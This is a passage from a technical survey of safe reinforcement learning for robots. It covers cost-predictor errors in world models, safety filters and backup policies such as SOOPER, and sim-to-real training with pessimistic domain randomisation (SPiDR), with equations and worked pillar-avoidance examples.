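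After the same number of steps, both learned-model agents had lower training cost than the model-free PPO-Lagrangian with the same kind of tight limit on all five tasks with wheeled robots. SPOWL's cost was 16% to 47% lower, and SafeDreamer's was 28% to 60% lower. SPOWL also earned much higher returns, so its advantage at equal return is probably larger. On the two legged tasks, SPOWL had slightly more training cost than PPO-Lagrangian, which had learned almost nothing. In the results of *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, all the model-free agents have a return of zero with Doggo and the best has 5.1 with Ant, although the paper says they learned both tasks.

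SafeDreamer failed with Ant because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and Ant's may end sooner, so it could not start collecting data. Its results with the wheeled robots were also worse in these tests than Huang and colleagues reported. The changed observations and computed costs may explain part of the difference, as may the fact that a competitor chose the settings.

The SPOWL paper acknowledges that the method may violate constraints early in training. Likewise, As and colleagues call safety during learning an open question. They suggest giving the agent the rule that links states to costs, so that it might learn to avoid violations entirely from simulated experience.

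### When the cost predictor misses a hazard

Without such a rule, the cost predictor adds an error of its own. For a model that predicts full states, the simulation lemma gains a second term. If $\hat c$ is the predicted step cost and $\hat J_c$ the total predicted cost,

$$J_c(\pi) - \hat J_c(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\big] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[c - \hat c\big]$$

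where both expectations are over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The first term is the familiar effect of wrong next states. The second remains even if every next state is right. A latent model has both errors, but they are harder to separate because nobody can read a position directly from a code.

If a predictor detects four out of five contacts and never gives a false alarm, an episode with a predicted cost of 25 has a true cost of about 31. Optimising the policy can widen this gap. If the missed contacts all involve vases, a policy that takes short cuts through the vases gets extra reward at no predicted cost. Raising the multiplier does not help, even if it responds to real costs, because it multiplies a predicted cost of zero.

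To correct such a mistake, the predictor needs recorded collisions, which the safety paradox makes rarer as the policy improves. If one recorded step in 1,000 is unsafe, a predictor that always answers "safe" is right 99.9% of the time. LAMBDA therefore gives unsafe examples extra weight in training. With a weight of $w$, the best possible prediction for a state with a true contact probability of $p$ is

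$$\hat c = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $w = 10$, this is about 0.09, or nine times the true risk. The weight therefore also acts as a safety margin, but the predicted cost no longer estimates the real one.

Overestimating costs, by contrast, can make a planner reject safe plans. SafeDreamer's planner scales the predicted cost of a 15-step plan up to a whole episode. For a 1,000-step episode with a cost limit of 2, it accepts only plans with a total predicted cost below 0.03. Huang and colleagues could not set the limit to zero for camera tasks because the predictor may give a small positive cost even in a safe state, and the planner would then reject every plan.

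The available measurements show the consequences of these errors, not how often a predictor misses a hazard. In Huang and colleagues' ablations on goal tasks with the Point robot:

- Without the training signal from image reconstruction, the agent's reward still rose, more slowly, but its cost did not fall.
- A larger code led to a greater reduction in cost.
- More weight on unsafe examples tended to bring the cost down sooner.

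In SPOWL's ablations, by contrast, adding a decoder to reconstruct observations did not improve safety and clearly lowered the return. This is probably because SPOWL's lidar input is already a compact description of nearby obstacles, whereas an image encoder may drop a small hazard unless training forces it to keep the details.

SPOWL also has five networks that estimate long-term cost, and averaging their estimates to form training targets worked best. Using the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, while using the highest made the estimates too high and the solutions worse. In the easier goal task with the Point robot, training costs were higher under pure planning. SPOWL's developers attribute this to a shortage of unsafe examples, which makes the networks learn costs more slowly.

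### Tested failures and defences

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 works and found few experiments that check both a model's confidence in hazardous situations and the risk of the plans chosen with it. Good average accuracy is no substitute for these checks, because a planner can exploit the model's remaining errors.

Two studies in the review found that moving or highly predictable backgrounds can use up an image model's capacity and lower its performance. One remedy is to train the model to encode only what affects reward. Wang and colleagues point out that the omitted details may still matter for safety. For example, a vase beside the route has no effect on the reward until someone adds a penalty for breaking it.

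PIGDreamer addresses state aliasing directly by giving the world model extra information about the true state during training, while the final agent uses only its ordinary sensors. However, it was tested in simulation, where the true state is available. ActSafe explores where it can learn most, but only with policies that pass a pessimistic safety test.

A world model can also serve as an alarm. In an experiment with a real quadcopter, researchers detected unexpected forces by comparing the model's predictions with what the aircraft did. Wang and colleagues note that the experiment demonstrated detection but not recovery, because the alarm may come too late for a backup controller to prevent a crash.

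## Safety filters and backup policies while real data are collected

Before each step in the real environment, a *safety filter* checks the action that the learning policy proposes and replaces it if it could lead to an accident. The filter needs to do both because detecting danger prevents an accident only if something safe can take over in time.

The filter determines which actions the robot may execute in the real environment. Whether the agent optimises its policy on recorded data or in simulated rollouts is a separate choice. The two are easy to confuse because several model-based methods change both at once, including SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues tested on the race car.

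| | Agent optimises on recorded data | Agent optimises in a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning policy acts unchecked | CPO, PPO-Lagrangian | CMBPO, SMBPO |
| Another policy can take over | Recovery RL | DRPO, SOOPER |

If a method in the bottom right cell has few violations, the reason may be the takeover, the learned model or both. In Yu and colleagues' ablations of DRPO, for example, the backup policy reduced violations on its own.

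### One dangerous step

Suppose the running example's robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a pillar 45 cm ahead, with no room to steer around it. It needs 40 cm to stop under full braking. The learning policy's next action would keep the robot at the same speed for a tenth of a second. The robot would then be 35 cm from the pillar and still need 40 cm to stop, so a collision would be unavoidable. The filter has to act now, and it can respond in several ways.

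*Action correction* changes the proposed action only as much as needed to make it safe. Here the closest safe command is to brake at about half strength, because full braking from the next step onwards would then stop the robot just short of the pillar. The learning policy still proposes the next action.

A *recovery policy* is a second learned policy that takes over when a violation looks likely and guides the robot back to a safe state. In Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021), the task policy pursues only the reward and leaves safety to the recovery policy. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* that this separation requires earlier data containing unsafe as well as safe trajectories. Somebody therefore has to cause accidents before training starts, and a count of violations during training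 leaves those accidents out.

A *backup policy* takes over in the same way, but the method assumes that it is safe. It may be a simple braking rule, or a cautious policy that takes a long way round the pillars. The method relies on this assumption instead of learning from recorded accidents what is dangerous.

### Why training without violations needs prior knowledge

Müller and colleagues argued that an agent that knows neither the costs nor the dynamics can't recognise an unsafe action before trying it. A known safe policy is one way out, provided that its cost is strictly below the limit. Suppose it has an expected cost of $c_0$ per episode, the limit is $d$, and no episode can cost more than $C_{\max}$. If the agent tries a completely unknown policy in a random fraction $p$ of its episodes, the expected cost stays within the limit as long as

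$$(1-p)\,c_0 + p\,C_{\max} \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{d-c_0}{C_{\max}-c_0}$$

If the safe policy has a cost of 5 per episode, the limit is 25 and the maximum possible cost is 1,000, the agent may try the unknown policy in about one episode out of 50. If the safe policy's cost is exactly 25, the agent may never try the unknown policy. The further the safe policy's cost is below the limit, the more often the agent may explore.

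This scheme satisfies the CMDP, but each trial could still be a disaster. Better algorithms use data from the safe episodes to keep a set of all dynamics that fit the data, and run only policies that meet the limit under the worst dynamics in that set. At first, little more than the known policy may qualify, but its data shrink the set, which allows similar policies and gradually a wider range of behaviour. DOPE (Bura and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of pessimism about cost with optimism about reward in problems with few states and actions, and also assumes a known safe policy. Wendl and colleagues consider DOPE close to their own approach, but note that methods of this type become too computationally demanding in high-dimensional problems.

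### Certifying actions with an ensemble

Gronauer and colleagues developed a form of action correction for robots with continuous states. It requires a controller that performs the task poorly but keeps the robot safe within a small region, and data that this controller has collected. Five neural networks learn the dynamics from these data. At each step, the filter receives a proposed action $u_t$ and looks for a plan $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$ that solves

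$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u_t - v_0\|^2$$

subject to two conditions. For each network, the filter computes a *tube*, a chain of ellipsoids that should contain the robot's future states despite noise and prediction error. Every tube must stay within the constraints for all $N$ steps, and every tube must end in a region from which the robot can stay safe. The robot executes $v_0$. If the solver finds no plan at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the previous one, which already leads back to safety.

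The final region starts as the set of initial states. During training, it grows to include states for which the solver has found a plan, after a delay that makes it harder for the agent to exploit new model errors. The region must grow slowly enough to exclude states from which the robot can't return, but quickly enough for the agent to learn something new.

The safety argument needs four assumptions:

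- A safe backup controller exists.
- Episodes start where this controller is safe, and the final region never extends beyond that set.
- Disturbances are bounded, and the dynamics change smoothly.
- The tubes capture the robot's real trajectories.

Gronauer and colleagues call the last of these very strong, because a model is accurate only near its data.

The method was tested on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-joint arm and a simulated drone, with five seeds per task. The initial data came to 8,000 steps, or less than three minutes at 50 steps per second. The method had significantly fewer violations than the constrained learning algorithms in the comparison, including CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, but its final return was slightly lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's. The theory rules out violations if its assumptions hold, but some still occurred, so at least one assumption must have failed in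 practice.

In an extra experiment, Gronauer and colleagues added a physics formula to each network, with parameters that were 20% off. This cut violations by roughly another factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone, which suggests that the accuracy of the model affects the number of violations. A crude hand-built model can therefore be useful even when most of the knowledge comes from real data.

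The solver was another weak point. It found no solution on zero to 2% of steps for most tasks, but on about 39% in the worst case on the arm. After $N$ failures in a row, the filter replaces its strict constraints with large penalties, so the robot may then execute an uncertified action. Gronauer and colleagues also searched for good settings for each algorithm and reported only the best setting for each. On a physical robot, constraint violations during that search would also count.

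The method does not yet scale to Safety Gym. The solver's computation grows with the cube of the planning horizon. It also grows with the square of the number of neurons per layer, so Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons in each hidden layer. The permitted region must also be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An empty rectangular room meets this condition, but the floor around a pillar does not, because a line between two points on it can pass through the pillar.

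### What a perfect filter would cost

A filter blocks actions, so many researchers expect it to lower the return that the agent can eventually reach. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not. Their proof uses the largest set of states, $\Omega^*$, within which some policy can keep the robot forever without any risk of failure. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ has two properties:

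1. For every state in $\Omega^*$ and every proposed action $a$, the executed action $\phi(s,a)$ is safe.
2. If $a$ is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

An agent that learns behind such a filter can therefore execute every safe action and no others. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of executing action $a$, then

$$\sup_{a \in A} Q(s, \phi(s,a)) = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

where $A$ contains all actions and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the safe ones. The best return behind the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. Oh and colleagues also show that training is free of failures and that an algorithm that converges in ordinary problems still converges behind the filter. The filter has to stay in place after training, because the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions.

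The second property is hard to achieve. A filter that enforces twice the necessary braking distance is safe, but it may block a narrow passage between two pillars, and the agent will then learn the best detour. To block exactly the unsafe actions, the filter needs the boundary of $\Omega^*$, which depends on the dynamics the agent is supposed to learn. Even with known dynamics, the standard numerical method for computing this boundary does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and the observations in these tests have at least 40.

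The set $\Omega^*$ must also be nonempty. If the noise is Gaussian, as the theory behind SOOPER assumes, any action could lead to any next state, even if the chance is very small, so no action is free of risk and $\Omega^*$ is empty. The theorem applies to systems with bounded disturbances, whereas SOOPER allows a small expected cost and a small probability that its guarantee fails.

### Zero violations, with help from a simulator

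Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with the Car robot in Safety-Gymnasium. The car had to avoid four fixed pillars and a wall in the Goal task, and only a wall in the Circle task. Both filters use a fallback policy that the researchers trained for 2 million steps with reinforcement learning, along with a network that estimates how safe each state is.

The *value-based* filter looks up this estimate and overrides the proposed action if the value is too low. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action if the simulated car comes to a stop without an accident. This test can guarantee safety because a stopped car stays safe among fixed pillars. It would not if the obstacles moved.

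The agent with the rollout-based filter had no violations in any of the five runs on either task. The agent with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or SAC, whose only safety signal here was that an episode ended at the first violation. Both filtered agents reached final returns at least as high as those of CPO and SAC. In the Circle task, where fast driving pushes the car towards the wall, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned much faster, probably because it wasted less time on crashes.

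The figure of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which lasted 100,000 steps on the Goal task and 150,000 on the Circle task. Training the fallback policy took 13 to 20 times as many steps, and the comparison excludes any accidents in those steps. The guarantee also requires simulated trajectories to match the real ones, so the filter presumably used the benchmark's own physics engine. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations. On a physical car, this search would itself cause violations.

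The agent used with these filters is model-free and learns entirely from data in the environment where constraint violations count, but its safety comes from extensive training in a simulator.

### When the filter hides the mistake

A filter can slow learning by replacing different proposed actions with the same one. In the pillar example, the learning policy might propose accelerating, keeping its speed or braking at quarter strength. The filter changes all three to braking at half strength, so the robot reaches the same next state and receives the same reward. The agent gets no indication that braking at quarter strength was the best of the three proposals. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

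There are two ways to train an agent with a safety filter that corrects its actions. The agent can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic has to learn the filter's effect from data, or it can treat the filter as the last layer of its policy and differentiate through the correction. Under mild assumptions the optimal values are the same, but aliasing, where different proposed actions are corrected to the same action, harms the second method more. If a small change in the proposed action doesn't change the corrected action, the derivative in that direction is zero and the policy doesn't improve.

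A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to how much the filter changes the agent's action. Markgraf and colleagues report that this often works better than a constant penalty or none, and a 2025 experiment with real quadrotors confirmed this. With a perfect filter, the penalty does not lower the best possible return, since a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. With suitable remedies, differentiating through the filter matched or beat treating it as part of the environment on a range of tasks.

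The size of a correction is an imperfect measure of danger, however. A large change in steering may hardly matter on open floor, while a small change in braking may decide whether the robot hits the pillar. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, therefore compare the consequences of the two actions. If $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $\varphi$ measures how dangerous a state is, the *imaginary cost* of proposing $a$ when the filter executes $a^*$ is

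$$\varphi(f(s,a)) - \varphi(f(s,a^*))$$

Suppose $\varphi$ is the robot's braking distance minus the distance to the pillar. Keeping the same speed would leave the robot 5 cm short of the space it needs, while the corrected action leaves it exactly enough, so the imaginary cost is 5 cm. The imaginary cost of full acceleration is 16 cm, if acceleration is as strong as braking, and that of braking at quarter strength is about 2 cm. The agent can use these costs to distinguish the three proposals without executing any of them.

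Sun and colleagues want a policy that stays safe without the filter. They prove that if a policy incurs no imaginary cost during an episode with the filter, it follows the same trajectory without the filter and has no violations. To compute this cost, the agent must know where the rejected action would have led. They assume an exact model during training, deterministic dynamics and at most one dangerous obstacle at a time. A robot that learns in the real world has no exact model, but it can fit a model to its data. SOOPER uses its learned model for a similar purpose.

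### SOOPER: the cost so far plus the cost of retreat

SOOPER stands for Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in Reinforcement Learning. It starts with a backup policy $\hat\pi$, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. During an episode in the real environment, SOOPER adds up the cost that the robot has already incurred and estimates what it would still cost to execute the proposed action and then retreat with the backup policy:

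$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

If $\Phi_t$ is below the limit $d$, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

The estimate $Q_c$ comes from the learned model and is deliberately pessimistic. For every step of the imagined retreat, SOOPER adds an uncertainty penalty of $\lambda\|\sigma(s,a)\|$ to the cost, where $\sigma$ measures how unsure the model is about the next state. In an invented example without discounting, with a limit of 25:

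| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted cost of action and retreat | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross open floor | 10 | 6 | 5 | 21 | Learning policy |
| Enter an unfamiliar gap | 10 | 8 | 9 | 27 | Backup policy |
| Enter the gap after collecting more data | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 | Learning policy |
| Enter the unfamiliar gap with no cost so far | 0 | 8 | 9 | 17 | Learning policy |

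The robot may take more risk early in an episode or after a stretch without contact, because it has more of its cost allowance left. The rule also helps with the robot that jams itself against a wall for 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40, because SOOPER adds up the contacts as they happen and switches to the backup policy long before the thousandth.

The proof of safety assumes that $Q_c$ is at least as high as the true expected cost. If the learning policy's action at step $t$ passes the test, the expected total cost would then stay below $d$ with the backup policy taking over immediately afterwards. At step $t+1$, either the next action passes its own test, which gives a new guarantee of the same kind, or the backup policy takes over and the previous guarantee applies. If the first action fails the test, the backup policy acts from the start, and its expected cost is within the limit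 by assumption.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy in every training episode meets the cost limit. They assume:

- The environment's noise is independent and Gaussian.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known bounds on how fast, and the dynamics belong to a known class of functions of limited complexity.
- The model is calibrated, so its predicted range always contains the true dynamics.
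- The backup policy meets the limit under all dynamics that seemed plausible at the start, and from every state it incurs no more cost than the best feasible policy would.

The limit applies to the expected discounted cost, so a single episode may still exceed it. One violent collision can also use up the whole allowance in a single step, before the backup policy can take over. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states.

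### Optimistic practice that stops at the takeover

Between episodes, the agent practises in the learned model. Simulated collisions do no harm, but an agent that simply maximised reward there would keep proposing actions that trigger the backup policy in reality and never find out what its own policy can achieve. SOOPER therefore ends each simulated rollout where the backup policy would take over. The last reward is a pessimistic estimate of the return the backup policy would collect from there.

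Suppose a route through the gap would earn a reward of 12 but triggers a takeover, after which the backup policy would earn 5. A safe route beside the gap earns 9. In the shortened rollouts, the route through the gap is worth only 5, so the agent learns to take the safe route. An ordinary reward-maximising algorithm is enough in the simulation, without a separate cost constraint or multiplier. SMBPO also ends rollouts early, but it does so after a violation and applies a fixed penalty, whereas SOOPER ends them before a violation and bases the final reward on what the backup policy would earn from that point.

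SOOPER also gives the agent a bonus in simulation for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This addresses a weakness of CAP, whose penalty discourages the agent from collecting the data that would make the penalty unnecessary. In the real environment, the robot heads for the unfamiliar gap, gets as close as the trigger permits and records new data. These data reduce the uncertainty penalty, so the robot gets further the next time.

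For this combination, Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on the regret for reward over $N$ episodes:

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

$\Gamma$ is the most information that $N\log N$ observations could provide about the dynamics. The bound shows that the average loss per episode approaches zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which requires very smooth dynamics. The proof also assumes that the best policy's cost is strictly below the limit.

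Like SOOPER, ActSafe, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, guarantees safety during learning and a near-optimal final policy if its assumptions hold. ActSafe first explores without regard to reward, so the robot may do its task badly for a long time before it improves. SOOPER learns the task while it explores, and its regret bound covers every training episode.

### Benchmark results and the race car

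In their main benchmark experiment, which switches from altered to true dynamics, Wendl and colleagues used five tasks from the Real-World RL suite, Safety Gym and a race car simulation, with five seeds each. In the race car simulation, for example, the altered dynamics left out the forces between the tyres and the ground. The competing methods started from the same policies and used the same kind of learned model. They included SAILR, which also has a backup policy, and two standard CMDP solvers, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which have no safety guarantee during learning.

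SOOPER's highest measured cost during training was within the limit on all five tasks. On each task, its final return matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed within the limit. SOOPER also stayed within the limit in two further experiments. One used camera images of a cart and pole, and the other used a backup policy that came from 2 million recorded steps of Safety Gym's goal task. These results appear as charts, which show the ranking more clearly than the size of the differences.

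The ablations separate the effect of the takeover from that of the planning method:

- When the agent used CRPO to plan with costs but kept the takeover rule, training was still safe. It learned more slowly and reached a lower return than SOOPER.
- When rollouts no longer ended at the trigger, costs stayed high on the cart-and-pole and race car tasks. With the endings, the agent needed the backup policy less and less.
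- When Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in Safety Gym, a backup policy that simply braked also kept the robot safe, but the agent learned more slowly. Agents whose learning policy started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

So the takeover rule provides the safety, and the planning method and starting policy mostly determine how quickly the robot learns its task.

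On the physical race car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of its simulator-trained backup policy, and the average cost over five runs stayed within the limit throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted for more, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. In a second experiment, the backup policy came from 25,000 recorded real steps, roughly ten minutes of driving, and the average cost was again within the limit. A policy trained in the simulator had collected those steps, so this experiment still relied on simulation.

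The real-car experiment is stronger evidence than a benchmark alone because the agent was not given the car's real dynamics. But it covers only one car, one layout and five runs. The curves show averages, which can hide a violation in a single run. The benchmark figures have the same limitation because each measurement averages 128 trajectories. They support the claim that SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit, which is all its theorem guarantees.

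### When the uncertainty estimate or the backup is wrong

The proof of safety depends on $\lambda$, the weight of the uncertainty penalty, which has to be at least

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_\omega}$$

Here $\bar C$ is at least the maximum step cost, $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ scales the model's uncertainty so that it covers the true dynamics, and $\sigma_\omega$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 4$, $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_\omega = 0.01$, the formula gives about 29,700. A model uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 30 to the cost of a single step, more than ten times the usual limit of 2.5 on discounted cost, so the backup policy would be in control almost all the time.

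Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as an adjustable setting. On the cart-and-pole task, higher values made the agent meet the limit more reliably without much loss of return, while lower values gave better performance. They estimate the model's uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble. They found this reliable in practice, but there is no proof that the estimates are calibrated. If all the networks fail to predict the same hazard, the penalty is small where it should be large. The violations in Gronauer and colleagues' experiments show that an ensemble can certify actions that turn out to be unsafe.

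A backup policy can also be safe in most situations and fail in others. Suppose it has learned in a simulator to drive slowly around the pillars. The learning policy drives faster, so the backup might have to take over at 2 metres per second, and its training may never have included braking from that speed. SOOPER partly accounts for this by estimating the backup's cost from the state in which it would take over. If the model correctly predicts that the backup would crash at high speed, the backup takes over before the robot reaches that speed, but the takeover comes too late if the model wrongly predicts that the backup can brake safely.

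Wendl and colleagues tested two kinds of mismatch. In Safety Gym, they started from three backup policies that differed in caution, each cautious enough for the simulator error it had to cover. All three led to safe training and a good final policy. The researchers also added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the backup policies had trained without any. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all tasks. Neither test included a backup policy that was not cautious enough. With such a policy, the theorem no longer applies, and the robot may exceed the limit in its first real episode, before it has any data to correct the model.

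## Training entirely inside a simulator before real use

SOOPER starts with a policy trained in a simulator, then lets the agent keep learning in the real environment. Many engineers instead finish all the learning in simulation and deploy the policy unchanged, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*. In simulation, the agent can crash freely without harming anyone, and it can practise very fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At the race car's 60 steps per second, the same number of steps would take 39 days of driving.

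Such an agent has no training violations, because only breaches in the real environment count. To compare it with an agent that learns on the job, one has to count every stage at which something real can break:

$$V_{\text{real}} = V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{training}} + V_{\text{tuning}} + V_{\text{use}}$$

$V_{\text{data}}$ counts violations while people record data for the simulator, $V_{\text{tuning}}$ counts those during adjustments on the real machine, and $V_{\text{use}}$ counts those after deployment. Training in a simulator guarantees only that $V_{\text{training}}$ is zero.

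Training entirely in a simulator moves much of the risk to the first real run, when nobody has yet seen how the policy behaves on the machine. The policy is also fixed by then, so it can't adjust after a collision as a robot that is still learning could. If its constraint cost on the real machine averages 40 per episode and the limit is 25, it will exceed the limit by an average of 15 per episode until somebody stops it.

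### Hand-built simulators and models fitted once

Engineers can write a physics simulator without recording any accidents, so $V_{\text{data}}$ can be zero. Its errors come from things the engineers left out or measured badly, such as tyre grip. A learned model needs recordings from the real environment and tends to be wrong where these are scarce. To predict what happens when a car leaves the road, it usually needs data from a real car that has done so.

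The model-based agents in earlier sections refitted their models after every few episodes, so data from a real collision improved the next model. Hand-built simulators and models that engineers fit only once get no such correction, so the policy has to be safe despite errors that nobody has found yet.

### Domain randomisation and its average

Engineers rarely know a robot's exact mass, friction or motor strength. With *domain randomisation*, they choose a plausible range for each of these parameters and train the agent in many simulators, each with its own values $\xi$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$. The constrained version of the problem is

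$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_r^{\xi}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d$$

where $J_r^{\xi}$ and $J_c^{\xi}$ are the return and cost in the simulator with parameters $\xi$.

The constraint applies to the average over simulators, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the limit in one of them. Suppose engineers don't know whether a robot will drive on a dry or wet floor. They give each a probability of one half and set a cost limit of 25.

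| Policy | Average return | Cost on dry floor | Cost on wet floor | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 5 | 41 | 23 |
| Slow | 12 | 3 | 19 | 11 |

The fast policy meets the limit on average and earns more reward, so the optimiser selects it. If the real floor is wet, the policy's cost is 41 in every typical episode. The average is the wrong measure here because the probabilities describe what the engineers don't know about a single floor. It would be the right measure if the robot drove on a different floor each day.

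A wider range of simulators may not help. If the engineers add a rough floor, where the fast policy's cost is only 2, its average cost drops to 16, but the wet floor is as dangerous as before. When As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policies still broke the limit in the test environment.

Engineers could require the policy to meet the limit in the worst simulator, which would rule out the fast policy. Methods from robust optimisation do this, some of them with proofs of safety, but they are harder to scale, partly because the worst simulator for reward may not be the worst for cost. Even this stricter rule fails if the real environment is worse than every simulator. As and colleagues prove that this can happen with arbitrarily small errors. In one instance of their example, all simulators are identical:

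| First action | Chance of entering the costly state, simulators | Chance in reality | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| B | 50% | 60% | 49.5 | 59.4 |

The costly state also gives a reward, and the agent stays there forever, incurring a cost of 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$. With a cost limit of 59.4, the agent chooses A, which meets the limit in every simulator but exceeds it in the real environment.

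### A bound on the real cost

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) adds a safety margin to domain randomisation. It starts from a version of the simulation lemma that measures error by distance, so a prediction that is one millimetre off has an error of one millimetre. This error is the *Wasserstein distance* $W_\xi(s,a)$, the smallest average distance that the next states predicted by simulator $\xi$ would have to move to match the real ones.

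Suppose that moving the robot by one unit of distance changes its future cost by at most $L_c$. An error of $W_\xi$ in the next state can then hide at most $L_c W_\xi$ of future cost. Putting this into the simulation lemma and averaging over the simulators gives

$$J_c(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_c}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big]$$

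where the inner expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an $L_c$ of 10 per metre, an error of 1 mm per step can raise the real cost by about 1 above the simulated average. An error of 1 cm can raise it by 9.9, about four times the usual discounted limit of 2.5.

If the agent knew these quantities, it could add the worst case to the cost of each step:

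$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L_c}{1-\gamma}\max_{\xi} W_\xi(s,a)$$

The main theorem of As and colleagues shows that a policy whose average inflated cost in simulation is within the limit also meets the original limit in the real environment. This follows from the bound, because the penalty is at least as large as the bound's second term. The theorem assumes that some policy can meet the stricter limit, that the errors are finite and that $L_c$ exists. The last assumption generally fails when the cost is 0 or 1 depending on contact, because that cost jumps at the edge of a hazard and no finite $L_c$ covers states on both sides.

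### A penalty from disagreement

Nobody can compute $W_\xi$ without data from the real environment. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among $n$ randomised simulators that all start from the same state and execute the same action:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the next state that simulator $i$ predicts. Suppose four simulators with different tyre grip predict a car's sideways position after a slow turn as 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1 cm, and after a fast turn as 6, 10, 10 and 14 cm. The variances are 0.005 and 8. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.05$, the slow turn gets almost no penalty and the fast turn gets 0.4.

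Training works as follows:

1. Draw many simulators and run the current policy in each.
2. At every step, send the same state and action to $n$ further simulators and compute $v$.
3. Record $c + \lambda v$ as the cost of that step.
4. Update the policy with any method for constrained problems, and repeat.

CAP also adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost, but it estimates uncertainty with networks fitted to the agent's own data. SPiDR uses physics simulators instead, so it can apply the penalty before the robot has moved. In tests on three simulated robots, eight simulators were enough to stay within the limit, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

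The penalty is a sum of variances, so unlike CMBPO's measure of disagreement, it depends on the units the program uses for positions, angles and speeds.

### When all the simulators are wrong in the same way

Disagreement among the simulators may not reveal an error that they all share. If none of them includes the step at a doorway, they all predict that the robot will roll through, so $v$ is small even though the real robot tips over.

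A second theorem specifies when $v$ is a good enough substitute. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a) \;\le\; k_1\,v(s,a) + k_2\,\varepsilon + R_n$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants and $R_n$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The assumptions are:

- The real dynamics differ from the average of the simulators by at most $\varepsilon$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and so does each simulator.
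- The states stay within a bounded region.
- The simulators' predictions always have some minimum spread.

The term $k_2\varepsilon$ contains the errors that all the simulators share, and adding simulators does not reduce it. A penalty of the form $\lambda v$ can cover this term only if $v$ never gets close to zero, which the third assumption is meant to ensure. The penalty can then be far too large elsewhere. If the spread is 1 mm where the simulators share an error of 1 cm, a weight large enough to cover that error makes the penalty for a 1 cm spread elsewhere large enough to cover an error of 1 m. $R_n$ also grows with the number of states, so the theorem gives no usable number for a robot with continuous states.

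In the example with actions A and B, the simulators are identical, so they disagree only by chance. If the costly state is at position 1 and the harmless one at position 2, $v$ is 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, so the safer action, B, gets a slightly larger penalty. With $\lambda = 20$, the best policy under the penalty chooses A about half the time and has a real cost of 64.4, still above 59.4. The violation disappears only at $\lambda = 39.6$, and with any higher weight no policy meets the limit.

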